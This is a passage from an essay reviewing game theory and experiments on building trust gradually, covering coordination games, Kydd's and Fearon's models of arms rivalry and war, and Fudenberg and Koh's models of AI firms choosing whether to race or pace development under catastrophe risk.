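The difference disappeared by the second period. The players from the gradual path did not succeed more often in their new groups, and they earned slightly less than the others, though this may have been chance. They had come to think well of people in general, but many of their new partners had come from groups that failed. Confidence built in one group can therefore lead a player to lose money in another group whose members do not share it.

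In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006), Roberto Weber had studied a game in which the players' success also depended on the least cooperative member, but he changed the size of the group and kept the stakes constant. Large groups normally fail at this kind of game. Ye and colleagues report that groups Weber enlarged gradually coordinated better than groups that were large from the start. It was important that newcomers knew what the group had already achieved. The players in Beijing had no such information about their new partners, which may be why their early willingness to contribute didn't last.

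Larger groups are harder to coordinate when every member must contribute. If each member contributes with a probability of 90%, a pair succeeds 81% of the time, while a group of 12 succeeds 28% of the time. To match the pair, each of the 12 must contribute more than 98% of the time. A group that grows one member at a time can build confidence in its members before it depends on so many of them.

### When caution costs more than it saves

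Testing a partner at low stakes limits the damage if the partner cheats but delays the gains if the partner is honest. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) measured both effects in *Building trust*. They let some players choose how much to trust a partner and let others choose only between full trust and none.

In each round, a sender chose whether to trust a receiver, who could then honour the trust or default. The first number below is the sender's payoff and the second is the receiver's:

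| Sender's choice | Receiver honours the trust | Receiver defaults |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 24, 15 | 24, 15 |
| Low trust | 32, 22 | 20, 42 |
| Medium trust | 44, 36 | 12, 72 |
| High trust | 56, 42 | 0, 80 |

After each round, the pair had a 75% chance of playing another, so the sender could expect four rounds in total. The receivers' points also lost a third of their value each round, which made the receivers less patient. One in eight receivers was a computer that always honoured the sender's trust, and everyone knew this. Selfish human receivers had reason to imitate the computer at low trust so that the sender would raise the stakes, and then to default at medium trust.

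Without the intermediate levels, the sender has to decide whether to risk everything at once. Over four rounds, a sender who never trusts earns 96, while one who starts with high trust earns 224 from an honest receiver or 72 from one who defaults in the first round. Starting with high trust earns more on average if at least 15.8% of receivers are honest. The computer alone made up 12.5% of receivers, so only a few of the human receivers had to be honest as well.

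Kartal and colleagues ran this baseline game and three variations with 684 students in Vienna and Konstanz. They measured joint earnings on a scale where 0% means no trust at all and 100% means high trust that the receiver always honours:

| Version of the game | Honest receivers needed for full trust to pay | Joint earnings with intermediate levels | Joint earnings with full trust or none |
|---|---|---|---|
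| Baseline | 16% | 33% | 46% |
| Defaults cost the sender more | 26% | 27% | 31% |
| Trust brings the sender smaller gains | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Smaller gains, and three of eight receivers always default | 33% | 13% | 1% |

Only the differences in the first and last rows were statistically significant. In the baseline game, the option to start small reduced joint earnings. Senders used it much as the theory predicts, with 67% beginning at low trust and 9% at high trust. But enough receivers were honest for a bolder approach to work, so starting cautiously lost part of the potential gains. When three of the eight receivers were computers that always defaulted, full trust was too risky, and cooperation almost disappeared unless senders could start small.

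Once intermediate levels of trust were available in the baseline game, starting low was the senders' best strategy given how the receivers behaved. Receivers earned less when senders could start small, and senders did not earn significantly more, except in the version with the most dishonest receivers. Kartal and colleagues noticed that receivers tended to be more trustworthy when senders could choose only full trust or none, which offset some of the protection that low trust gave the senders.

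The result qualifies the case for starting small that Watson and others developed. It shows that people who care about joint gains should weigh the risk of betrayal against the value lost during a long test, but it does not show that full trust is safe. Kartal and colleagues raise this issue about microcredit, where lenders often begin with loans too small to help the borrower much.

### How fast the stakes can rise

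The groups in Beijing provide the clearest evidence about speed, because the gradual and sudden increases had the same starting and final stakes. The results show that a large jump can destroy coordination that smaller steps preserve. But the experiment tested only two speeds, so it cannot identify the best step size. The jump was also a surprise, and groups that expected it might have handled it better.

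The result may not apply to situations in which cheating pays. In the two-round prisoner's dilemma, a larger rise in stakes made the first round less informative. When the second round was nine times as large as the first, 78% of players cooperated in the first round and only 8% in the second. We would expect this if cheats wait for higher stakes, but the second round was also the last, so the design cannot separate the effect of the rise from that of the approaching end. Ye and colleagues suggest that their own groups did better at high stakes partly because their game did not allow free riding.

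Gradualism is also harder when players know when the game will end, because the stakes would have to rise while the value of future cooperation shrinks. Kartal and colleagues cite an experiment by Martin Brown and others (2004) in which employers and workers dealt with each other for a fixed number of rounds. The successful relationships had high wages and high effort from the beginning, rather than building up gradually.

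Slow change can also be the wrong remedy for a group that is already failing. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment by Offerman and van der Veen (2013), who used subsidies to revive contributions to a public good after cooperation had broken down. When the final subsidy was substantial, introducing it quickly worked better than raising it in steps. Small steps can protect the confidence a group has gained from success, but a group that has failed has no such confidence and may need a change so large that everyone expects the others to behave differently.

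The sums in all these games were small. An average player in Beijing earned about $3, enough for a day or two of meals on campus, and someone who lost a contribution of 14 points still had 6 left for that period. The students in Vienna and Konstanz earned about €33 on average. In the Wisconsin experiment, a point was worth three times as much in some sessions as in others, but Andreoni and Samuelson found no significant difference in behaviour. How they divided the points between rounds mattered much more. This supports the theory's emphasis on relative stakes, but nobody in these games risked a loss that would hurt for long after the session.

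The sessions were also short. Even the longest sequence of rising stakes took less than an hour, so a player who planned to cheat when the stakes were highest had to wait only a few minutes. In models where a partner's type is unknown, a cheat may have to behave well for decades. These experiments cannot show whether people or organisations would be that patient, or whether their partners would keep the stakes low for as long as the theory requires.

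## Arms rivals: small concessions and shifts of power

Players in these experiments risked a few dollars, but a state that disarms while its rival prepares for war may lose its independence. No court can enforce agreements between states. Even a state that arms only to protect itself can look threatening, so two peaceful states may arm against each other out of fear. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. Rivals may be able to escape it by making small concessions that show their intentions. But if the balance of power is about to shift quickly, war can break out even between states that know each other's intentions perfectly.

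### Osgood's graduated concessions

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reverse the arms race in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side would announce that it wanted to reduce tension, make a small concession without waiting for a treaty, and invite the other to respond. As the Belfer Center describes the strategy, the first side would answer a comparable response with a bigger concession, and so on. If the other side did not respond, the first could reverse its concessions without losing much security. Osgood insisted that no concession should weaken a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

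Countries tend to agree on arms reductions and troop withdrawals in phases, which Watson gives as an example of starting small. But an aggressor may also make small concessions to put its rival off guard.

### How large a concession has to be

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, showed that trustworthy rivals can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the theory in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). In his model, two states meet twice. Each is either peaceful, preferring mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, or aggressive, preferring exploitation. Neither knows the other's type.

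Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the model with second-round payoffs that correspond to the following points. A peaceful state gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if it exploits the other. An aggressor gets 2 if both cooperate and 3 if it exploits the other. Both types get 1 if neither side cooperates and 0 if the other exploits them. First-round payoffs are these numbers multiplied by α, the relative size of the first-round stakes.

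If there were only one round, a peaceful state would cooperate only if the chance that its rival was also peaceful was at least 50%. Suppose that this chance is 20%. The table shows what each type can expect over both rounds if its rival takes a first-round concession as proof of peaceful intentions:

| First-round stakes (α) | Peaceful state concedes | Peaceful state holds back | Aggressor concedes | Aggressor holds back |
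|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.48 | 1.28 |
| 50% | 1.70 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.70 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.80 | 2.40 |

If the first-round concession is 20%, both types of state would make it, so conceding does not show which type a state is. If it is 100%, neither type would concede. At 50%, only a peaceful state concedes, and two peaceful states can then cooperate fully in the second round.

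If t is the chance that the rival is peaceful, and is below one half, the stakes that separate the types are

2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t)

If first-round stakes are below the lower limit, an aggressor would concede to exploit its rival later. A peaceful state would lose too much if betrayed when stakes are above the upper limit. With t at 20%, suitable first-round stakes are between 40% and 67% of those in the second round.

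Kydd emphasises that some suitable concession exists however little the rivals trust each other. But the range of suitable concessions narrows quickly as trust falls. It runs from 10% to 11.1% when t is 5%, and from 2% to 2.04% when t is 1%. States can rarely value a concession that precisely, so the result offers little practical help to rivals who deeply distrust each other.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University with 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates. They told each player that the other had a one-third, one-half or two-thirds chance of being peaceful, and varied the first-round stakes from 20% to 200% of the second-round stakes. As Kydd's theory predicts, peaceful pairs cooperated most often in the second round after intermediate stakes in the first. At the lowest first-round stakes, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in that round were peaceful,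 compared with nearly 85% at the highest.

However, cooperation was much rarer than the theory predicts. Even at the best first-round stakes, just over 40% of peaceful pairs cooperated in the second round. When the chance of having a peaceful partner was one third, peaceful pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes.

Many peaceful players held back even though cooperation would have earned them more on average. In one of the most favourable conditions, cooperating in the first round had an expected payoff of $0.91, compared with $0.65 for defecting. Those who held back were also worse at guessing their partner's type (65% correct, compared with 79% for those who cooperated). Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people assume the worst without good reason, though risk aversion may explain part of the result. Experienced diplomats might do better than students.

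### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1963

On 10 June 1963, less than eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy announced that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same. According to Russia Matters, the Soviet Union stopped jamming Voice of America so that its citizens could hear the speech, and printed the full text in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. The two countries and Britain signed a treaty in August banning all but underground tests. The Belfer Center also lists reciprocal cuts in defence budgets, production of nuclear weapons material and troops in Central Europe.

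The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these exchanges "the Kennedy experiment" in a 1967 article and treated them as a test of strategies like Osgood's. They fit the strategy well, but it is not clear that Kennedy's announcement caused what followed. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, had met Khrushchev in April. According to American University, where Kennedy gave the speech, Cousins reported that Khrushchev was frustrated by Kennedy's lukewarm response. When Kennedy asked how he could reassure Khrushchev, Cousins suggested a speech. Kennedy's advisers also consulted Moscow informally before he gave it. So the two governments may already have wanted an agreement, especially after coming so close to war over Cuba.

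Kennedy also gave up little, because the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November and could go on testing underground. In Kydd's model, such a small concession would reveal little about American intentions, though it may have helped two governments that already wanted to cooperate to coordinate their next moves.

The reasons the process slowed are also uncertain. Etzioni reported that by autumn the administration was worried that hopes for further measures were too high. West Germany was objecting, and an election year was approaching. The Belfer Center notes that Etzioni overlooked further reciprocal steps under President Johnson.

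### Soviet concessions in the late 1980s

Mikhail Gorbachev made much larger concessions, such as his announcement in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops. Kydd argues in his 2005 book that these concessions eventually convinced even the most suspicious observers because an expansionist leader would not have made them. Kydd uses the history to illustrate his theory, not to test it, because models of this kind can explain almost any behaviour given suitable assumptions about what the parties wanted and believed.

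Other accounts put trust before the concessions. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up a whole class of missiles. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, argues that they would never have done this if Reagan and Gorbachev had not come to trust each other. *Accepting Vulnerability in the making of the INF Treaty* emphasises how Gorbachev's view of the United States changed, partly because of his advisers and partly because he understood that mutual fear was driving the conflict. He could then accept inspections that left his country more vulnerable. These accounts are compatible with Kydd's, since Gorbachev's trust may have made him willing to take risks that gave the Americans reason to trust him.

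A country may also reduce its army because it can no longer afford a large one, which makes the reduction weaker evidence of peaceful aims. Still, whatever the reason for the withdrawal of Soviet troops, it made an attack on Western Europe harder.

### Why a rising power cannot promise moderation

Reassurance helps when rivals are uncertain about each other's intentions. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that they may go to war even without such uncertainty. War destroys lives and wealth, so there are always settlements that both sides would prefer. But a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. Its declining rival may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning, to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once it is weaker, even if it does not expect to be attacked later.

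Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this to happen. Suppose that two states share a benefit worth 1 in each period. Either can start a war, and the winner takes all present and future benefits, but the war destroys part of them. The declining state prefers to fight now if

M₂ > 1 + δ(B − M₁′)

Here, B is the total value of present and future benefits without a war, or 1/(1 − δ). M₂ is the declining state's expected payoff from fighting now, and M₁′ is the rising state's expected payoff from fighting in the next period. The rising state can give up at most the whole benefit of the current period, which is 1. From the next period on, it will not accept less than M₁′, so it can credibly offer its rival no more than B − M₁′.

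Let M₁ be what the rising state could expect from fighting now. The condition is then equivalent to

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂)

The left side is the shift in power over one period, and the right side is what the two states together would save by avoiding war.

At δ = 0.8, the benefits are worth 5 in total. If war destroys 20% of them, victory is worth 4. Suppose the rising state would win a war now with a probability of 30%, so the declining state can expect 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 from fighting. The table shows what happens if the rising state's chance of winning increases to 50% or 80% in the next period and then stays there:

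| Rising state's chance of winning from next period | What it could then expect from fighting | The most it can credibly offer now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1 + 0.8 × 3.0 = 3.4 | Settlement possible |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1 + 0.8 × 1.8 = 2.44 | War |

The dividing line is about 69%. In the second case, both states would be better off if the rising state could promise its rival benefits worth 3, because the rising state would keep 2 instead of the 1.2 it can expect from war. But keeping the promise would require it to accept less in later periods than it could then get by fighting.

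When war destroys less, smaller shifts in power can cause it. If war destroyed only 5% of the benefits, a shift from 30% to 45% would be enough. Powell (2004) had already found the same commitment problem in models of coups and secessionist civil wars. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about countries competing to develop superintelligence.

### Slow and rapid shifts

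Suppose the rising state's chance of winning still goes from 30% to 80%, but over five periods instead of one. The two states can now avoid war if the declining state receives these shares:

| Period | Rising state's chance of winning | What the declining state could expect from fighting | Its share of that period's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2.8 | 88% |
| 1 | 40% | 2.4 | 80% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.0 | 72% |
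| 3 | 60% | 1.6 | 64% |
| 4 | 70% | 1.2 | 56% |
| 5 onwards | 80% | 0.8 | 16% |

The declining state loses only a little power each period, and the rising state can compensate it immediately. The rising state therefore does not need to promise future generosity, a promise it could break once it was strong enough. If the whole shift came at once, the declining state would need at least 1.36 in the first period, but only 1 is available.

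How slow the shift has to be depends on how much the rivals value the future. At δ = 0.95, the benefits are worth 20 in total, and the five-period rise leads to war. The rising state could expect 12.8 from fighting in period 5, which is worth 9.9 in period 0. That leaves at most 10.1 for the declining state, which can expect 11.2 from fighting immediately. If the rise took fifty periods, the rivals could settle again. Patience helped cartels and business partners cooperate, but here it also makes the declining state care more about its future weakness.

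The rising state can sometimes avoid war by limiting its own growth. In the sudden shift above, it could expect at most 1.2 if its rival attacked. If it limited its chance of winning to 65%, a settlement would be possible and would give it at least 2.08. Fearon suggests this explains the old European practice of compensation, in which states that gained territory let their rivals make gains too. Such a limit works only if the rival can see it and the rising state cannot easily remove it.

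### Concessions that shift the balance of power

A concession can weaken the side that makes it. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon notes that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press Finland for more, and that this may have contributed to the war that followed.

In a later model by Fearon, which Powell describes, one state can demand a little more territory in each period, and the other must accept the demand or fight. If small losses of territory cause only small losses of power, the states never fight. Suppose a state holds half of the disputed territory and its chance of winning a war always equals the share it holds. The whole territory is worth 1 per period, a war would reduce the state's payoff by 1, and δ is again 0.8. Its rival can take 4% of the territory in each of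 the first seven periods and the rest in the next two. Fighting is never better for the state than giving in, so it loses everything without a war. This is why Osgood's strategy makes further concessions depend on the other side's response.

War becomes possible if conceding a small piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, causes a large shift in power. Powell calculates that if states are very patient and war destroys 20% of the benefits, the rival's chance of winning has to increase by at least 25 percentage points for this to happen.

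### Betrayals that the victim cannot punish

The first betrayal in an arms rivalry may destroy the victim's ability to punish it, whereas a cartel firm that undercuts its competitors cannot prevent them from cutting their own prices in response. Fearon compares arms rivals to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again does not deter them, because a dead opponent cannot retaliate.

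The repeated dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows how much this matters. At δ = 0.8, a player who cheats gains 2 immediately and normally loses future cooperation worth 8. Suppose instead that cheating disarms the victim with probability e and that the cheat then gets 5 in every later round, a further gain of 8 compared with cooperation. The incentive condition becomes

2 ≤ 8(1 − e) − 8e

Cooperation therefore fails if e is greater than 37.5%. If e is 50% or more, it fails no matter how patient the players are. Osgood's rule that a country should keep its ability to retaliate fits this result, because forces that can survive a surprise attack reduce e.

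Powell shows that a large advantage from striking first creates the same commitment problem as a rising rival. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If war destroys 20% of the benefits, patient rivals cannot settle when attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Fearon doubts that this alone often causes wars. In 1914, European leaders believed striking first brought a great advantage, but they had previously lived in peace with the same military technology.

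### How well the theory fits past wars

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon is more cautious about the First World War, concluding that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk war but was not enough to cause it. They feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain its policy in the Balkans once it was stronger. But at the start of the crisis they also seem to have hoped that Russia would give way.

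A declining advantage does not always lead to an attack. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower wondered whether the United States might have to start a war at the most favourable moment. He was worried about the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely, but the United States did not attack.

The theory also doesn't easily explain wars that rising states start. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that in Fearon's and Powell's models, such states should keep the peace while their power grows. They cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that went to war.

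Uncertainty about intentions and the inability to make binding promises can also occur together. Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s while unsure how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain grew more confident that no concession it was willing to make would satisfy him. Powell uses this case to show that learning more about a rival can make war more likely. Haynes and Yoder have since found in their models that peaceful states can still reassure each other while power is shifting, though the shift makes this harder.

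## Two AI firms that can race or slow down: the formal models

Two firms that develop dangerous AI could face a disaster that ruins them both, whereas a state in an arms race can hope to win the war that may follow. Each firm therefore has a selfish reason to slow down. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when that reason is strong enough for firms to hold back without government intervention. Their paper appeared in September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, urged the industry to slow down so that safety research could keep up.

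### What racing and pacing are worth

In the model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past development. A firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profit at the rate e^(aA − bB). Its own progress therefore raises its profit at a proportional rate a, and its rival's progress lowers its profit at a proportional rate b. Since a is greater than b, both firms earn more if they advance together.

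A safety level, which represents the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g that is less than 1, and the firms cannot influence it. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm's capability is at or below this level. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, or the rate at which disaster strikes, may increase as capability gets further ahead of safety. The firms care only about their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm to everyone else, they would be more willing to slow down.

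Pacing means keeping capability at the safety level. If two firms start there and pace for ever, their profits grow at the rate g(a − b) without any risk. With a discount rate of r, this is worth

1/(r − g(a − b))

per unit of current profit. If both race, their profits grow at the faster rate a − b, but they face a hazard λ from the start. If the hazard is constant, racing is worth

1/(r − (a − b) + λ)

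(The discount rate has to exceed a − b, or racing without a disaster would be worth an infinite amount.)

Let a be 2, b be 1, r be 3 and g be 1/2, all rates over a long unit of time. If the firms discount the future at 30% a year, for example, one unit is ten years, and profits grow by about 5% a year under pacing and 10% under racing. Pacing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.40. At a hazard of 0.9, or 9% a year, racing is worth 1/2.9 = 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace. At a hazard of 0.3, racing is worth 1/2.3 = 0.435, so both would rather race and accept the risk.

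In reality, the danger probably increases as a race goes on. Fudenberg and Koh therefore define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level worth exactly as much as it is under the actual risk. If R is the value of racing, the effective hazard is

1/R − (r − (a − b))

Suppose the hazard is zero at the safety level and increases by 6.41 for each unit of capability above it. With the other numbers unchanged, racing is again worth 0.345, so the effective hazard is 0.9.

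### Low, intermediate and high risk

Fudenberg and Koh first consider Markov strategies, in which a firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the current safety level, and not on how the firms got there. What the firms can sustain then depends on the effective hazard:

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria in Markov strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and they cannot pace for ever |
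| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing are possible |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 1 | Pacing is possible, but racing in all circumstances is not |

The lower limit is each firm's net loss when both slow down. Each loses (1 − g)a because its own capability grows more slowly, but gains (1 − g)b because its rival's does too. If the hazard is smaller than this net loss, both firms do better by racing than by pacing. Neither can then persuade the other to pace forever, because a firm that races is guaranteed at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does.

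The upper limit is the growth a firm gives up if it slows down alone. Between the two limits, both firms gain from slowing down together, but neither wants to do it alone. Suppose the hazard is 0.9, and one firm is at the safety level with its rival 0.1 behind. If the leader slows down, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. Slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader if the rival then slows down too, and 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 0.345. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same once they are level.

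At a hazard of 1.2, the leader would slow down even if its rival never did. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.322, compared with 0.313 for racing throughout, because the leader faces no risk until the race resumes. Always racing is therefore no longer an equilibrium, since a firm that found itself ahead would slow down.

The firms also have to start pacing before they get too far ahead of safety. If they are above the safety level, they give up growth by pausing, but the danger remains until safety catches up. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms would pace forever if they started at the safety level, but would rather race forever if safety would take more than 0.12 units of time to catch up, or about 15 months on the ten-year scale.

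Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier, mainly because the firms give up less growth. If g were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a hazard of 0.3 would be enough to make pacing worthwhile. When the hazard is constant, the limits do not depend on the discount rate, unlike in the repeated dilemma, where patience determines whether cooperation is possible. Patience helps if the hazard increases during a race, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers that come later.

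Firms whose strategies depend on the whole history can sometimes do better than pacing. If the hazard is constant and between the two limits, and a is greater than r + λ, they can take turns racing, much as players in the repeated dilemma can take turns defecting. Both then earn more than they would by pacing, but they expose themselves to disaster, so the best arrangement for the firms is not always the safest.

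### Pacing has to pay at every later level

Firms can also use racing as a punishment, as in the grim trigger, where both pace until one stops pacing and then both race for ever. Proposition 3 of the paper shows when this works for a wide range of profit functions. The hazard must never exceed (1 − g)a, where a is now the lowest proportional return to a firm's own capability at any level. Racing is then the best response to a rival that races, so the threat is credible. No equilibrium can then give a firm less than joint racing would. Under these conditions, the firms can pace for ever if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing at every capability level they will reach.

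The temptation to cheat doesn't appear in this condition, because each firm sees the other's progress immediately. A firm that starts to race never gets a period in which its rival still cooperates, so it only exchanges the value of joint pacing for the value of joint racing.

With exponential profits, the firms need to compare pacing with racing only once. If both capabilities increase by x, the value of pacing and the value of racing are both multiplied by e^((a − b)x). At a hazard of 0.9, pacing is therefore worth 16% more than racing however advanced the firms become. The same is true in the repeated dilemma, where multiplying all future stakes by a constant doesn't change how cooperating compares with defecting.

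The comparison can change if returns to capability grow faster than this. Suppose the hazard is 0.6, so that pacing is worth 0.40 and racing 0.385 while a is 2. Suppose also that both firms know a will rise to 2.5 once capability passes a certain level, perhaps because AI can then do a new kind of work. Above that level, pacing is worth 0.444 and racing 0.476, so the firms will race. A plan to pace for ever therefore fails from the outset, even if that level is far away. A hazard that increased with capability could make pacing worth more than racing again, but in this model the hazard depends only on how far capability is ahead of safety.

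The firms might still slow down for a while and start racing as they approach that level. If they see each other's progress immediately, agreeing on when to start racing does no harm, because a firm that starts early gains no lead. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a known end makes cooperation unravel.

If firms observe each other with any delay, pacing unravels again. A firm that starts racing slightly before the agreed date gains a lead that its rival notices too late. If the hazard is below (1 − g)a, that lead is worth more than the extra risk. Both firms therefore want to start before the date, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier date. As before, the unravelling requires common knowledge of when pacing will end, which real firms are unlikely to have.

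### The lag between development and deployment

AI companies usually have internal models that outsiders have not seen. In an extension of their formal model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new AI model becomes visible only after a fixed lag L, when the firm deploys it, and that it affects profits and risk only from then on. A firm can therefore race in secret for L units of time and gain a lead of (1 − g)L. Its rival starts racing on finding out but can't catch up.

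Take the example with a constant hazard of 0.9, and count time from the moment when the first secretly developed model could be deployed. While the rival still paces, the cheat's profits grow at the rate a − bg = 1.5. Discounting and the hazard reduce their value at the rate 3.9, so the net rate of decline is 2.4. After the rival starts racing, growth slows to 1 and the net rate of decline is 2.9. Cheating is therefore worth

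1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9)e^(−2.4L)

Without a lag, this equals 0.345, the value of joint racing. It rises toward 0.417 as the lag grows. Pacing is worth 0.40, so the firms can sustain it as long as e^(−2.4L) is at least 0.232. This holds for lags of up to 0.61 units of time, or about six years on the ten-year scale.

A lower hazard shortens this limit considerably:

| Constant hazard | Value of joint racing | Longest lag that pacing survives | On the ten-year scale |
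|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | Pacing impossible | Pacing impossible |
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 11 months |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1 or more | 0.333 or less | Any lag | Any lag |

At a hazard of 1 or more, a firm does not gain by racing even if its rival never responds, so the lag no longer matters. If one unit of time were one year, all the rates would be ten times as fast, and the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 would be about seven months.

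Patience matters once there is a lag, even if the hazard is constant, because cheating then brings a gain at first and a loss later, as in the repeated dilemma. If the discount rate doubled to 6, the longest lag at a hazard of 0.9 would fall from 0.61 to 0.29.

Firms can therefore benefit from showing each other their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten or remove the lag, and some developers have since promised to allow such evaluators. Anthropic has said that an effective pause would require each developer to verify that the others had stopped. But a collective pause might violate antitrust law, according to Lawfare.

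Transparency makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. With any lag, joint racing remains an equilibrium even if the hazard is very high. If two firms are level and one slows down alone, it loses profit without reducing the risk, because its rival is still ahead of safety.

### How far a race goes if stopping is final

In these models, a firm can pause and resume whenever it likes. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which appeared two months earlier, both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and they cannot resume. The model has no safety level to catch up with. The risk comes from developing new technology, not from using it, so once both firms have stopped, they are safe and keep the profits from what they have built. While either is still developing, the hazard depends on the more advanced firm's technology.

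A firm that could not be overtaken would continue as long as the proportional increase in its profit from further progress exceeded the hazard. Fudenberg and Koh use this rule to set a lower and an upper limit on how far the technology advances when each firm can see the other stop. The technology advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the starting point. It advances no further than the point at which a firm would stop if it believed that its rival was about to stop too. That belief is too optimistic while the rival continues, so once even a firm that held it would stop, neither firm has a reason to go on.

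Suppose two firms compete for shares of a market. When they are level, further progress raises a firm's profit at the rate 0.8, of which 0.3 comes from a better product and 0.5 from taking customers from the rival. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at the rate 0.4, reaching 0.8 after 3.47 units of time, which is the upper limit. A firm far ahead of a rival stuck at the starting point has fewer customers left to take, and would stop after 1.91 units. The chance that a disaster has happened is 44% by that point and 78% by the upper limit, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms go to the upper limit. So even with perfect transparency, competition can lead both firms to continue well past the point where a firm with a stuck rival would stop.

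Transparency does prevent the firms from going further. At the upper limit, a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and then prefer to stop too, so either firm can end the race. This reasoning is again backward induction, but here it helps the firms cooperate.

### Slow news

Stopping first is risky if the other firm learns of it only after a delay. The other firm keeps developing in the meantime, which reduces the first firm's profit and prolongs the danger. Fudenberg and Koh let the delay vary at random around an average. They find that if the average delay is too long, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

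In one of their examples, profits are again exponential, with a = 0.5, b = 0.25 and a discount rate of 0.1. The hazard is constant at 1, so both firms would want to stop immediately if each knew that the other would stop too. Racing for ever is an equilibrium only if the average delay is at least 15 units of time, which is surprisingly long because a race at this hazard ends in disaster after one unit on average. A firm that stops alone would probably be ruined long before its rival noticed. But even a small chance of reaching safety is worth taking, because two firms that have both stopped can expect profits worth 10 units of current profit, compared with 1.18 from racing for ever.

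If detection is faster than this, both firms eventually stop. But the last to stop gains a small lead, so each prefers the other to stop first, and both may wait. The wait is short if detection is fast. In general, when detection is fast enough, the technology passes its upper limit by an average distance that is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

### Doubts about the rival

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop if stopping was in the rival's interest. Now suppose that either firm might be a type that never stops. Two rational firms can then end the race in two ways. One can stop first and hope that its rival is rational and will notice and follow, or both can stop at the same moment because each expects the other to.

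The outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational. With the numbers above and an average delay of 2 units, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three zones of trust:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 8.7% to 17.4% | Rational firms either stop immediately or never stop |
| Above 17.4% | Rational firms can stop immediately, and are less and less likely to race for ever as trust increases |

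If the chance is 50%, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4% in any equilibrium. These thresholds are low because the firms are patient and the technology is very dangerous, so safety is worth much more than racing. In the middle zone, a firm will stop if it expects a rational rival to stop at the same time, but it will not stop first.

Faster news does not always help when trust is low. Suppose the chance that the rival is rational is 8.3%. If news is delayed by 3 units of time on average, the firms can stop together at the start. If the average delay is 1 unit, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With faster news, a firm loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped, but if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. At an average delay of 0.5 units, a firm is willing to stop first because a rational rival would follow quickly, so racing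 for ever is no longer an equilibrium.

Small improvements in monitoring could therefore make matters worse for rivals who barely trust each other. This holds only if the firms have no other way to learn about each other. They cannot test each other at low stakes, as new business partners can, because each firm can stop only once.

### Risk that remains after the firms stop

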